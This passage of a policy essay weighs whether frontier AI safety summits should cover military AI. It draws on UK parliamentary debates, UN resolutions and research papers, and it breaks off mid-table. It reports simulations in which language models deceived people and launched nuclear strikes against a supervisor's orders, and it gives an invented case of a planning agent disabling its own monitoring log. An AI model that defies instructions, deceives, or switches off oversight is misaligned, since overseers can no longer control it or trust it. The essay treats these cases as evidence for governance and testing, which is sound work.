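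Some of the other forums were also newer than the argument suggests. The General Assembly began to consider military AI only in 2024, the year after Bletchley (UNODA, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*). Before that, groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. In November 2025 a committee of the Assembly approved a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 5. The United States and Russia were among the five (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). A government has a weaker case for leaving a subject off one agenda because other forums cover it if it then votes against work on the subject in those forums.

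### Freedom of action

The British government also objected to new rules in its reply to the Lords, warning that adversaries use international pressure and legal instruments to constrain legitimate research while pursuing unsafe uses themselves. If two states sign a ban and only one stops work, the ban helps the state that continues in secret. The government wanted "freedom of action" to develop lawful defences against such a state.

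It was wary even of defining an autonomous weapon, because it feared campaigners would treat a definition as the first step towards a ban. The committee's proposed definition looked at what a system could do, so a ban based on it might cover a system that its operators had prevented from acting autonomously.

In Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), Lord Hamilton, a former defence minister who sat on the committee, gave the example of Phalanx, a defence system on Royal Navy ships that can fire on incoming missiles under manual control or fully automatically. A broad ban on autonomous weapons could cover it. Closing the debate for the government, the Earl of Minto called a swift agreement on a new instrument "a gift to our adversaries". The worry about cheating persisted in 2025, when Britain's strategic defence review judged competitors unlikely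 to adhere to common ethical standards, according to a passage quoted in a Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief.

This argument applies wherever governments meet. A treaty drafted in the UN weapons talks would constrain British research just as much as one drafted at a summit, and in practice more, since summit declarations aren't binding. Anyone who accepts the argument in full should oppose a new legal instrument in every forum, whereas the separation requires only that states discuss military AI somewhere other than the summits.

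It also fits badly with the government's praise for the UN talks as the best place to advance negotiations. Britain had recently joined the consensus on a mandate to write down the elements of an instrument, and the same document lists this among its achievements. The two positions may be compatible because a consensus forum lets Britain take part and still block a text it dislikes. That would fit Jones's remark about blocking, though the government did not give this explanation.

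A narrower argument would better support keeping military use out of the summits. A summit attracts campaigners and headlines, and tired leaders there might accept a loose definition that legal experts would have caught. Britain's own record weakens even this argument, because Britain endorsed the Political Declaration and co-hosted REAIM in Seoul, and both produced texts on military AI in public. According to Hansard, Lord Lisvane, who chaired the Lords committee, drew the opposite conclusion from the government's wish to promote safe AI around the world, arguing that Britain had to lead in pressing for an early agreement.

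### Secrecy and expertise

Science ministry officials mostly do not know how an army uses a model, and the officers who do know cannot describe it in front of a rival's delegation. In discussing scrutiny at home, the British government said that defence work limits how far officials can consult outsiders and that Parliament must learn about classified programmes through special channels. A minister who has to be careful with a parliamentary committee would have to be far more careful at a summit with Chinese officials and American companies.

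*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a study of civilian rules, leaves out defence and national security, partly because governments often do not publish their rules in those fields. A researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether it is secret or does not exist. Summit delegates comparing how their armed forces govern frontier models would face the same gaps. Safety work can also reveal secrets. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing whether a model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive national security information.

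Another argument for separation concerns researchers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that blurred boundaries between civilian and military research reduce international cooperation and deter people from humanitarian work. They may also create physical danger, because under the law of war a civilian object that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target. It is unclear how this rule applies to a data centre that serves both hospitals and an army. The paper recommends that institutions keep civilian and military staff, models, infrastructure and funding apart. A supporter of separation could apply the same reasoning to diplomacy and argue that scientists cooperate more freely when no defence ministry is present. But the paper also calls for technically informed regulation of military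 AI, and the companies and scientists who attend the summits hold much of the knowledge this requires.

The Lords committee answered, in a passage printed in the UK Government reply, that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability", since Parliament has established ways of handling sensitive material. Bletchley's organisers also found ways to handle it. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had given government testers "logging-free access", under which the companies would not use the testers' inputs in any future model. Governments can also discuss rules without describing specific systems. Delegates could debate whether an independent body should test a model before a military headquarters relies on it, without naming the headquarters or the model.

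### A short meeting with a narrow subject

Of the arguments for leaving out military use, the hosts came closest to making the one about focus. In its scope paper, the UK government said the summit needed a "small and focused discussion" over two days, with about 100 participants, and should complement other international work without duplicating it. Berry defended the choice in October 2023 against critics who wanted more attention to jobs and disinformation, telling UKTN (2023) that frontier risks were an important piece of the puzzle but only one piece. Neither source mentions military use, but the reasoning applies to it too.

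Even the narrow subject of frontier AI left much to settle. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the definition of frontier AI had been contentious before the talks. Participants left Bletchley still divided over whether companies should release their models for anyone to download and alter, and over how poorer countries fit into an industry that a few firms dominate. The organisers had begun only that summer. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, praised the result as a substantive contribution to governing AI and noted how precisely the government had defined the summit's scope.

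Later experience has strengthened the case for a narrow agenda. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, argued that the event was too crowded and had too many agendas to produce a meaningful agreement. It recommended that smaller, specialised gatherings develop solutions for larger meetings to take up. The article is not about military AI, but its criticism would apply to adding another large subject.

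The limits of a two-day meeting explain why one summit left out military uses much better than they explain why four did. According to Hansard, Baroness Hodgson, another speaker in the Lords debate of April 2024, congratulated the government on Bletchley and hoped that future summits would discuss weapon systems. The organisers had already heard about the subject before Bletchley, when participants in events held by the UK government raised autonomous weapons as a direct threat to life, although the government's summary does not show how many of them did so.

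By 2026 the format was very different. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people at the New Delhi conference and expo, according to Chatham House, and a meeting that large could have included defence if the host had wanted it. A supporter of focus could still say that one more topic would have made a bad agenda worse. In that case the remedy is a smaller meeting on a narrower subject, which could be how armed forces use frontier models.

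## The case for putting military use on the summit agenda

In a report published on 1 December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee welcomed the summit but noted that it "did not cover defence". In the same passage, which Computer Weekly quotes, the committee told the government that the international cooperation it had endorsed in the Bletchley Declaration should include AI in autonomous weapons. It also encouraged ministers to apply the declaration's principles to AI in defence, which Britain could do without anyone else's consent.

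That stopped short of asking for a military session at the next summit. Baroness Hodgson went further in the Lords debate of April 2024, saying she hoped future summits would discuss weapons. In the same debate Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, called Bletchley a great success but said it should have considered defence, among other subjects. The minister who closed the debate responded to neither remark, according to Hansard.

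These critics did not oppose military AI. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, observed that the committee's members all came from the political and military establishment and were never likely to oppose new weapons. According to Drone Wars UK, the committee also found it "surprising" that the government wanted to confine discussion of autonomous weapons to the UN expert group, which had achieved nothing substantive in the previous year. That criticism weakened the claim that suitable forums already existed, though it is less persuasive since the expert group adopted its report in September 2026.

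### The government's answer on Bletchley's principles

The UK Government replied in February 2024 that Bletchley's principles were "well aligned" with its own principles for defence AI, because both called for AI that was human-centric, trustworthy, safe and responsible. Those words would fit almost any government's AI policy. The Government also promised to "examine options for applying the principles more explicitly" when it next refreshed its AI policy.

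Campaigners were unimpressed by the government's reply to the committee. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) judged its tone by the closing paragraph, in which the government presented the committee's call for caution as a reflection of its own approach. According to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, other critics thought the reply merely confirmed a course ministers had already chosen.

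The first good opportunity to keep the promise came that November, when the Ministry of Defence issued its main directive on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive does not mention the Bletchley Declaration. It implements five ethical principles that the ministry had adopted in 2022, the year before the summit. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress report the ministry published that October, traces its policy from the 2022 principles to the 2024 directive without including Bletchley as a step. The government apparently had not used the option it said it would examine.

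The directive does cover some of what worried people at Bletchley. It applies to language models in several roles, and the Ministry of Defence warns that a believable but wrong answer could mislead an operator. Staff must halt the development or use of a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. But the ministry's own officials rate the risk, and the most serious cases go to one of its top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. At Bletchley, by contrast, companies agreed to let a government body test their models.

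The Lords committee said little about why defence belonged with frontier AI. Other critics have made four main arguments for including it, which depend on quite different facts.

### States as misusers

Bletchley's scope paper was aimed at misuse by non-state actors. A safety regime with that aim leaves out armies, which use more force than anyone else. The British government did not keep to that limit when it wrote about defence in its reply to the Lords. It warned that "certain nations and groups" might misuse AI in illegal, unsafe or unethical ways, and said the defence ministry would work with the new AI Safety Institute to understand threats from frontier AI. So it accepted that states could misuse AI, although it had adversaries in mind.

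The argument holds only if military use of AI can cause the kinds of harm that the summits deal with, and if existing rules fail to prevent that harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), by Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, provides some evidence on the first point. It reviews two sets of experiments with language models in simulated crises.

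In the first set of simulations, from 2024, five AI models played the military or foreign policy leaders of imaginary countries. They could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate early, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. The second set, from 2025, covered 12 newer models. Some deceived people without being told to, or launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not solve the problem.

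All these models are now old, and simulations differ from real headquarters, so the results are better evidence of what to test for than of how a current model would behave. Still, a model that launches a strike in violation of its orders is a clear case of loss of control, which was one of the two main subjects at Bletchley. This could happen even to an officer who was obeying every law.

The argument for including armies is stronger on loss of control than on deliberate misuse, even though critics usually make it about misuse. On misuse, a defender of the separation could fairly reply that armies, unlike terrorists, are bound by the law of war, answer to a chain of command and fear retaliation, so a two-day summit might sensibly concentrate on people who face none of these restraints. This reply does not work for loss of control, because holding a commander responsible does not stop a model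 from acting against its instructions.

### Military rivalry and the race

Critics also argue that military competition speeds up the development whose risks the summits are meant to manage. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, the 2025 position paper that recommends keeping civilian and military research apart, describes how this might happen. Nobody knows how much AI will change warfare, so officials who are afraid of underestimating it spend heavily, and their rivals spend more in response. The same uncertainty may also lead governments to restrict publications, travel and exports, which would make civilian cooperation harder.

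Earl Attlee gave the Lords an example from Ukraine, where each side jams the other's drones. Jamming makes a drone useless if it needs a radio link to its operator, but a drone that can find and attack a target by itself keeps working. According to Hansard, Attlee thought a country fighting for survival would have to use autonomous drones if no treaty prevented it.

That explains a race in drones, but critics who want the summits to take up military uses also need to show that military rivalry drives the development of frontier models and that a summit could do something about it. The first claim was doubtful in 2023. Lord Hamilton said in the same debate that defence research used to benefit private industry, but that private technology companies now spend so much that defence benefits from them. The minister put the defence ministry's spending on AI research in the previous financial year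 at a little over £54 million, a tiny sum by the standards of the leading AI companies. Those companies were competing for customers and would have done so without any military involvement. But Fujimoto and Benz point to a growing number of partnerships between these companies and defence contractors, so the claim is more plausible today.

Verification is a problem for the second claim. Fujimoto and Benz compare AI with the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from outside, but the treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. No instrument can do the same for an AI model. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, but their methods are not yet good enough to settle a dispute between rival governments.

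Fujimoto and Benz concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, in which states reassure each other through openness without agreeing to limits. Even modest openness can be difficult. When the Lords committee asked for an annual figure for defence spending on AI, the UK Government replied that it could not easily separate the AI from the systems that contained it, and compared the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone.

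All this counts against using the summits to negotiate limits on military AI, but less against using them to discuss verification. Scientists who evaluate frontier models already attend the summits, and arms-control diplomats need their help to find out what could be verified.

### Hypothetical attacks and present harm

Megivern, a contributing fellow at the American think tank Defense Priorities, made the most direct criticism of the summits a month after the Seoul meeting of May 2024. Megivern called military use the "elephant in the room" and pointed to Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying targets in Gaza, as proof of what poorly regulated AI could already do in war. Megivern argued that governments' wider efforts on AI safety would be ineffective without rules for military AI.

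*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, similarly argued that debate about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, had focused on whether someone might use one to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It said this focus had crowded out discussion of intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where armies were already using AI and civilians' lives were at stake.

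In the April 2024 Lords debate, one speaker said Lavender's database had reportedly identified 37,000 potential targets, and another said a human reportedly considered each one for about 20 seconds. At that speed, one officer could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At ten minutes per target, the review would take about three years. A human formally makes the decision in both cases, so a rule that requires only human approval would permit either.

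This is good evidence that military AI needs attention, but weaker evidence that the summits drew attention away from it. That would require governments to have done less about military AI because they were busy with frontier AI. Lord Clement-Jones noted in Hansard that the UN produced its first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, the same month as Bletchley, and that Britain supported it. Drone Wars UK thought pressure from the Lords committee might have influenced Britain's decision to support it. At least in this case, British officials dealt with both subjects at once.

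The example also does not match the remedy. Lavender, as the Lords described it, is a database of suspected enemies, not a general-purpose model. A frontier AI summit would have to widen its subject to include it, whereas REAIM already covers it. The remedy in *Mind the Gap* is to consider keeping military systems and personal data apart from commercial models. Governments could discuss that at a summit, but it calls for more separation between civilian and military AI.

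*Mind the Gap* is more relevant to the summits than the Gaza example because it is about the models the summits discuss. If armies use those models for intelligence and targeting, a summit on the models' risks is leaving out one of their uses, and a defender of the agenda cannot say that military AI is a different technology. The defender can still say that preventing a biological attack is worth a meeting of its own, even if no such attack has happened yet, because most safety work is about preventing things that have not happened. The choice then depends on how likely and how severe each harm is, and neither Megivern's article nor the Lords debate includes an estimate of either.

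### Authority over companies

Companies may be less willing to listen to a government that asks them to accept limits but exempts its own armed forces. The Lords committee made a related point when it urged Britain to "lead by example" on autonomous weapons, though it was concerned with Britain's influence on other states.

This would matter only if companies based their behaviour partly on whether they think a government is being consistent. Where there is a law, they mostly have to follow it either way. A state can, for example, forbid private citizens to own missiles while keeping its own. Consistency might matter more for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary, but leading developers signed those six months after a summit that had left out military uses. The exemption may have made them less careful about keeping their promises since then, but this is speculation.

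Governments' dependence on the companies is a more serious concern. The Lords committee found that the Ministry of Defence paid AI specialists about half as much as commercial employers did. According to Hansard, Lord Mitchell, who sat on the committee, doubted that officials used to buying from traditional arms manufacturers were suited to dealing with Silicon Valley. A ministry that needs a company's model but has too few people who can assess it will find it hard to be strict with that company. A summit session might let governments compare what they ask of the same suppliers, which would make it harder for a company to play one government off against another, though it would not give the ministry better staff.

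This is the weakest of the four arguments as it stands, because it rests on a guess about how companies react. The point about dependence is better supported, but a government could deal with much of that dependence domestically by paying its specialists more.

### What a merged agenda would contain

A host that wanted to add military use would first have to decide how much of it to include, since nobody needs a summit on army payrolls. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* offers a usable test. A system needs special oversight if it meets two criteria:

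- It cannot work without modern AI methods such as neural networks, and those methods bring risks of their own, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
- It contributes to decisions about lethal force with some degree of autonomy, even if it only gives advice and a human supervises it.

The following table applies the test to four examples.

| System | Depends on modern AI, with its particular risks | Contributes to decisions about lethal force | Special oversight? |
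|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that proposes targets to an officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that uses a neural network to choose targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that answers soldiers' questions about pay | Yes | No | No |
| 1980s weapon that homes in on radar signals | No | Yes | No |

The test covers the language model that proposes targets, which falls outside the UN weapons talks, and excludes most ordinary office software. It would also exclude a model that only summarised intelligence reports, unless somebody could show that its summaries affected decisions to attack. That could be hard to show in practice.

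The same paper recommends a voluntary group of states that would write shared standards for testing these systems and update the standards as the technology changed. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal how the systems worked. This would suit the summits because AI safety institutes already work on test methods. But each state would have to trust the others' results.

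Nuclear weapons would be harder to agree on. The Lords committee's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) called for Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. The 2025 position paper is a little less strict. It would forbid AI to make launch decisions, even under human supervision, and would either ban or tightly limit AI advice on nuclear strategy. The UK Government has promised only that humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That leaves room for AI in early warning or analysis, which the committee's ban would rule out.

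The position paper also calls for a ban on "AI generals", systems that give orders to human soldiers. A program could still suggest a route to a commander, but it could not order a platoon to take it. However, tired commanders under pressure may approve whatever the program suggests, in which case the distinction would make little difference to the soldiers.

Fujimoto and Benz also want governments to agree, before they deploy autonomous weapons, on how to communicate about accidents. If one country's AI system fires on another country's forces by mistake, its government may be unable to explain why or to promise that it will not happen again. The other side might reasonably suspect a deliberate attack. Such a plan would not require anyone to give up a weapon, so it may be one of the easier items to agree on.

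Their most ambitious idea is to monitor, and perhaps limit, the computing power that countries use for military AI, while leaving civilian AI alone. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in general ones, and they propose research to find out. Frontier models pose a problem for this plan because a company may train one for civilian customers and sell it to an army a year later, when most of the computing power has already been used. A limit on military projects alone would miss that training, and extending the limit to include it would mean restricting civilian AI too.

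Neither position paper proposes that the frontier AI summits do any of this. The 2025 paper calls for a new standing forum for its standards. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to work with arms-control specialists, and cite as a precedent the Pugwash conferences, where scientists helped reduce the role of nuclear weapons in international politics. Both papers make a good case for bringing people who understand frontier models into discussions of military AI, but governments could do that without putting frontier AI safety and military AI on the same agenda.

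## The case for separate forums with formal links

A third position keeps the negotiations separate but lets knowledge and people move between them. Governments would go on discussing frontier models at the summits and military uses elsewhere, while both sets of meetings shared research, test methods and accident reports. The reasoning is that a state accepting a limit on its weapons wants to know what its rivals are giving up in return, but it can use knowledge of why a model fails under pressure whatever they do.

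The United Nations is a good place to examine this idea because the same 193 members already handle both subjects in the General Assembly.

### Two tracks in one General Assembly

In 2024 the United States helped start separate UN tracks for civilian and military AI. Its March resolution on safe and trustworthy AI left out military uses. In October it joined 21 other states, including the Netherlands and South Korea, in sponsoring the draft on military AI that became General Assembly resolution 79/239. That resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), affirms that international law applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, from the first plans to decommissioning. It asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, and to invite contributions from the Red Cross, scientists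 and industry. It also states that "this resolution does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain", which the March resolution had addressed.

That boundary is hard to apply to a frontier model. The sponsors counted design, development and testing among the stages of a military system's life, but a private company usually does all three for a general-purpose model before any army buys it. Does the resolution cover the training of a model that an army adopts a year later? The answer depends on what counts as the military domain, and governments had not settled that. When they met in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss the subject, "What is the 'military domain'?" was the first guiding question on the agenda, according to UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). (UNODA is the UN's disarmament office.)

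The UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (June 2025) summarises governments' submissions and lists existing and emerging proposals for rules. It is a record of opinions rather than a scientific assessment.

In resolution 80/58 of December 2025, the General Assembly then provided for the three-day exchange in Geneva and told UNODA to send a factual summary to the First Committee, its committee on disarmament. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, although the United States had sponsored the process a year earlier. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States argued that determining the future of AI at the UN grossly violates national sovereignty.

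The Assembly also passed resolution 80/23, which demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained.

On the civilian side, the UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in a resolution that Digital Policy Alert dates to 26 August 2025. The Dialogue grew out of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's general agreement on digital technology, and is a forum for discussing the panel's findings. Military AI, by comparison, had a collection of governments' views and a three-day meeting.

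### What the June 2026 exchange produced

The Geneva exchange, held from 15 to 17 June, was the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole. Its agenda went well beyond autonomous weapons and overlapped with the summits' subjects at several points. UNODA asked delegations to discuss the difference between AI safety and AI security, how civilian models might help or harm cybersecurity, and what they could learn from the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. UNODA also invited companies to demonstrate their products. Marta Bo, a researcher who took part, welcomed the attention to decision-support systems, according to the Asser Institute (2026).

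States agreed on little except further talks. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the measures under discussion ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure, and the United States did not attend.

Most states present wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept a consensus-based dialogue involving all the big powers, and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. Just Security calls this proposal perhaps mischievous, since American objections had already prevented the commission from meeting formally that year, and any single state can block its decisions.

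Many governments wanted to know what would happen to the UN weapons talks before they committed to a second process, but the First Committee met in October, a month before the conference that would decide the matter. The committee still adopted a third yearly resolution on 30 October, with 171 states in favour. The resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026). Three weeks later, the November conference extended the weapons talks with the aim of developing regulations by 2028, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026).

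Military AI will thus have two UN processes as well as REAIM. During the Geneva exchange, Kenya offered to host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. Governments already have trouble connecting the military forums to one another, and connecting them to the safety summits as well would add to the difficulty.

### The Oxford memo on the summits' scope

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published plan for the summits and is relevant to this position, although its analysis of scope does not discuss military use. It is a policy memo written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative shortly before the Paris summit. Its 30 authors included Yoshua Bengio, researchers at Google DeepMind and scholars at Chinese institutions, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation. Organisers of earlier summits took part in a workshop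 that informed the memo.

They compared three possible scopes:

- the safety of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley Park
- the safety of advanced AI together with its benefits, as in Seoul
- advanced AI together with wider subjects such as the future of work, as in Paris.

They recommended keeping advanced AI at the core, because no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems. They warned that a wide agenda could draw the summits into broader social and regulatory debates. The first track would bring the leading AI companies together with about 16 members, including China and the United States. The second would cover how AI could serve the public, and the host could invite many more countries to it.

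Velasco and colleagues define advanced AI by what a system can do, whoever uses it. This makes it harder for a defender of the separation to use the warning about wide agendas against a military item. A frontier model that plans naval operations fits their definition, though the small network that steers a cheap drone probably does not. They also want the first track to deal with cross-border risks and "other geostrategic topics", which leaves some room for a military question. They concede that a focus on advanced AI may create artificial divisions within AI governance, but they think the focus is still worthwhile.

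They are more specific about links, recommending regular engagement with the UN's work on digital governance and with the network of AI safety institutes, for example by aligning meeting schedules and sharing information. These arrangements are not specific to civilian AI, however, and a host could set up the same ones with REAIM or with the dialogue that the First Committee approved in October.

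### Sharing science and test methods

One link could be a chapter on military use in the scientific report that the summits receive. The report's experts would review published research on how frontier models behave in military tasks, so that delegations in both sets of meetings could argue from the same evidence. The experts could compare the experiments in which models escalated simulated crises, identify which results held up in newer models, and explain how far a simulation can predict conduct in a real headquarters. The Secretary-General's report contains no such analysis. Fujimoto and Benz make a similar recommendation, that AI researchers work with arms-control specialists, though they do not call for a chapter.

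Secrecy is the obvious obstacle, because experts limited to public experiments might describe old models in hypothetical wars and miss the systems that armies use. Delegations would still learn something from a chapter listing what nobody outside the armed forces could find out. Politics could be a worse obstacle. If governments had to approve the wording, one of them might delay the whole report, including the chapters on biological and cyber attacks, over an example from its own war.

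Test methods would be easier to pass on. Suppose an AI safety institute has a test that gives a software agent a long job and a chance to switch off the monitoring that slows it down. The institute could give a defence ministry the tasks, scoring rules and software. The ministry could then replace the civilian job with a military one, run the test on its own network and keep the results, so the institute would not need to learn which unit uses the model or for what.

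This resembles the voluntary group in the 2025 position paper on technically informed regulation, whose members would each test their own systems. In June, UNODA took a small step in the same direction by inviting delegations to describe how they test military AI and where their tests fall short.

A model that passes a civilian test may behave differently once a defence ministry has retrained it on military data or connected it to other software. A ministry that uses such a test therefore has to repeat it after every important change, but nobody can force the ministry to do so or to act on a bad result.

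Membership is also a problem. At the start of 2025 the network of institutes included nine countries and the European Union's AI Office, but not China. Velasco and colleagues warn that if the summits relied heavily on the network, China and other outsiders might feel excluded and engage less. An institute could avoid this by publishing its tests, but developers could then train their models to pass them, which would make the results less informative. Perhaps the best compromise is to publish the method and keep the exact tasks private.

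### Reporting incidents

Governments might want to report AI incidents to each other for two reasons that call for different systems. One is to learn from faults, which can take weeks and needs a common way of describing what went wrong. The other is to keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, which may have to happen within minutes and needs a direct line between people who can speak for their governments.

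Civilian and military users have a strong reason to learn from each other's faults because they may run the same model. A fault that appears first in a naval planning system could appear next in a hospital. The invented example below shows how a navy might report such a fault while withholding most of what an enemy would want to know.

*Illustration: a navy's planning agent switches off its monitoring during an exercise*

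| Detail | The navy's own record | Version for other governments and the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and the navy's changes to it | Name and version |
| Task | Resupply of a particular group of ships | Long planning task with access to other software |
| Failure | Agent disabled a log that slowed it down | The same |
| Discovery | Name of the officer, time and place | A human noticed several hours later |
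| Remedy | New access rules on the ships' network | Agent can no longer change its own logging |

Even the shorter version reveals to a rival which product the navy uses. The developer could report the fault without naming its customer, but other governments would then depend on the account of a company with reasons to play down a failure.

Several people and governments have proposed parts of such a system. Irma Arguello, who spoke at the June exchange, includes incident communication among the practical measures in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*. Fujimoto and Benz want states to settle, before they deploy autonomous weapons, how they will communicate about accidents. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports a September 2026 proposal for the United States and China to set up an alert system for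 AI safety problems that could threaten national security. The proposed system's scope depends on the danger rather than on who is using the AI, so it could cover a runaway civilian agent as well as a military one.

A direct line, unlike a database of faults, works only if the receiving government believes a message sent in a crisis, and an attacker would also say that its system had malfunctioned. Regular messages about minor faults in peacetime might build some trust, which is one reason to run both systems.

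### Meetings, people and permanent bodies

The simplest link is to hold meetings one after the other. On 18 and 19 June 2026, straight after the UN exchange, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held its Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva. Diplomats could stay for both, as could the researchers and company staff who had spoken at the exchange. Switzerland could do something similar in 2027, when it hosts the frontier AI summit in the same city as the weapons talks. Kenya, which is due to host REAIM and belongs to the network of AI safety institutes, could invite the network's testers to Nairobi without changing the agenda of either series.

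A shortage of time and staff is the main thing that could prevent this. Just Security describes "process fatigue" after a run of UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and reports that states of all sizes already struggle to participate properly. Holding two meetings in one week saves a small delegation a flight, but its two or three diplomats still have to master both subjects. Different guest lists are another obstacle, because REAIM's organisers have not invited Russia. A summit that met alongside REAIM would have to either join that dispute or explain why it had not.

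In September 2025, REAIM's expert body, the Global Commission on REAIM, proposed a permanent dialogue mechanism and an expert network. Both were meant for military AI, but either could link that field to frontier AI safety if it included people who test frontier models. An official buying a language model for an army could then ask someone who had already examined it.

RSIS attributes the absence of both from the A Coruña text to caution about creating new bodies, which need ongoing funding and staff. That explanation is consistent with diplomatic fatigue, although support for REAIM was also falling.

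Parts of both ideas have since reappeared at the UN. The First Committee's structured dialogue is a step towards regular discussion. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on the last day of the June exchange, and its director, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, had helped to fund it. The United States is therefore helping to fund a permanent UN body on a subject that its diplomats refuse to discuss at the UN. It may treat the two differently because a research institute cannot vote on anything.

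The centre comes closest of these bodies to linking the two fields in practice. In October 2026 it planned a forum on military AI for people from every relevant sector, voluntary guidelines for industry, and work on how armed groups misuse AI. Such misuse was one of Bletchley's main concerns, and a disarmament institute has now taken it up. The guidelines would apply to decisions companies make during design and development, the same decisions that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments cover. But ABC News found Geiss vague about what the forum would do.

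### Too weak to matter, or strong enough to do damage

A sceptic can fairly object that none of these links obliges anyone to do anything. A ministry can ignore a test, a navy can decide that its accident is too secret to report, and an expert network's advice may reach a general after he has bought the system. The June exchange led to little more than further talks. The links could even do harm if governments cited them as proof that they were dealing with military AI.

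How much formal links would help depends on why armed forces might use frontier models badly. If officials do not know how the models fail, links that gave them better tests and a list of known faults would help, and officials would have reason to use them, since no commander wants an unreliable system. If officials understand the risks and accept them to keep up with a rival, which is largely what people worry about in a military race, more knowledge will change little.

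The opposite objection is that links would carry military disputes into the civilian talks. In the June exchange, for example, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of imposing ready-made solutions on everyone else, according to Just Security. China accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies. China's complaint concerned how a government regulates private developers, which is a subject for the summits, so in this case a civilian dispute had entered a military meeting.

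Leaving out military uses has not kept the UN's civilian talks calm either. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European objections. Russia had drafted it, according to a Russian diplomat quoted in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Less than a month earlier, 171 states had supported the text on military AI. The two votes were on different questions, and many governments may have been reacting to Russia's authorship rather than to the subject. Still, the votes show that who proposes a text can divide states more than whether it covers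 military uses.

The risk of spreading disputes between forums depends on the kind of link. It is greatest where governments have to agree on common wording, as they might for a chapter in a shared report, because one angry state can then delay everybody. An institute that hands over a test and asks for nothing back creates little risk. A government that wanted to try formal links could start with tests, since a ministry can adopt one without anyone else's approval and drop it if it proves useless. Incident reports would come later and need more trust, because a ministry that sends one is admitting a failure.

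## Does leaving out military use win agreement among the major powers?

The main argument for leaving military use out of the summits is that it stops rivals from agreeing. If so, the United States and China should both join texts that leave it out, and at least one of them should refuse texts about it. Between February 2023 and February 2026, governments issued ten texts that can test this prediction, six at the frontier AI summits and four in the military forums. The prediction was right for five of the ten.

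Two of the failures should not count against the argument, because China was not in the meetings that issued those texts. Without them, the argument holds in five of eight cases, which is better but hardly decisive.

### Who endorsed what

| Text | Date | Subject | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Military | 50 to 60 states | Yes | Yes |
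| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Civilian | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
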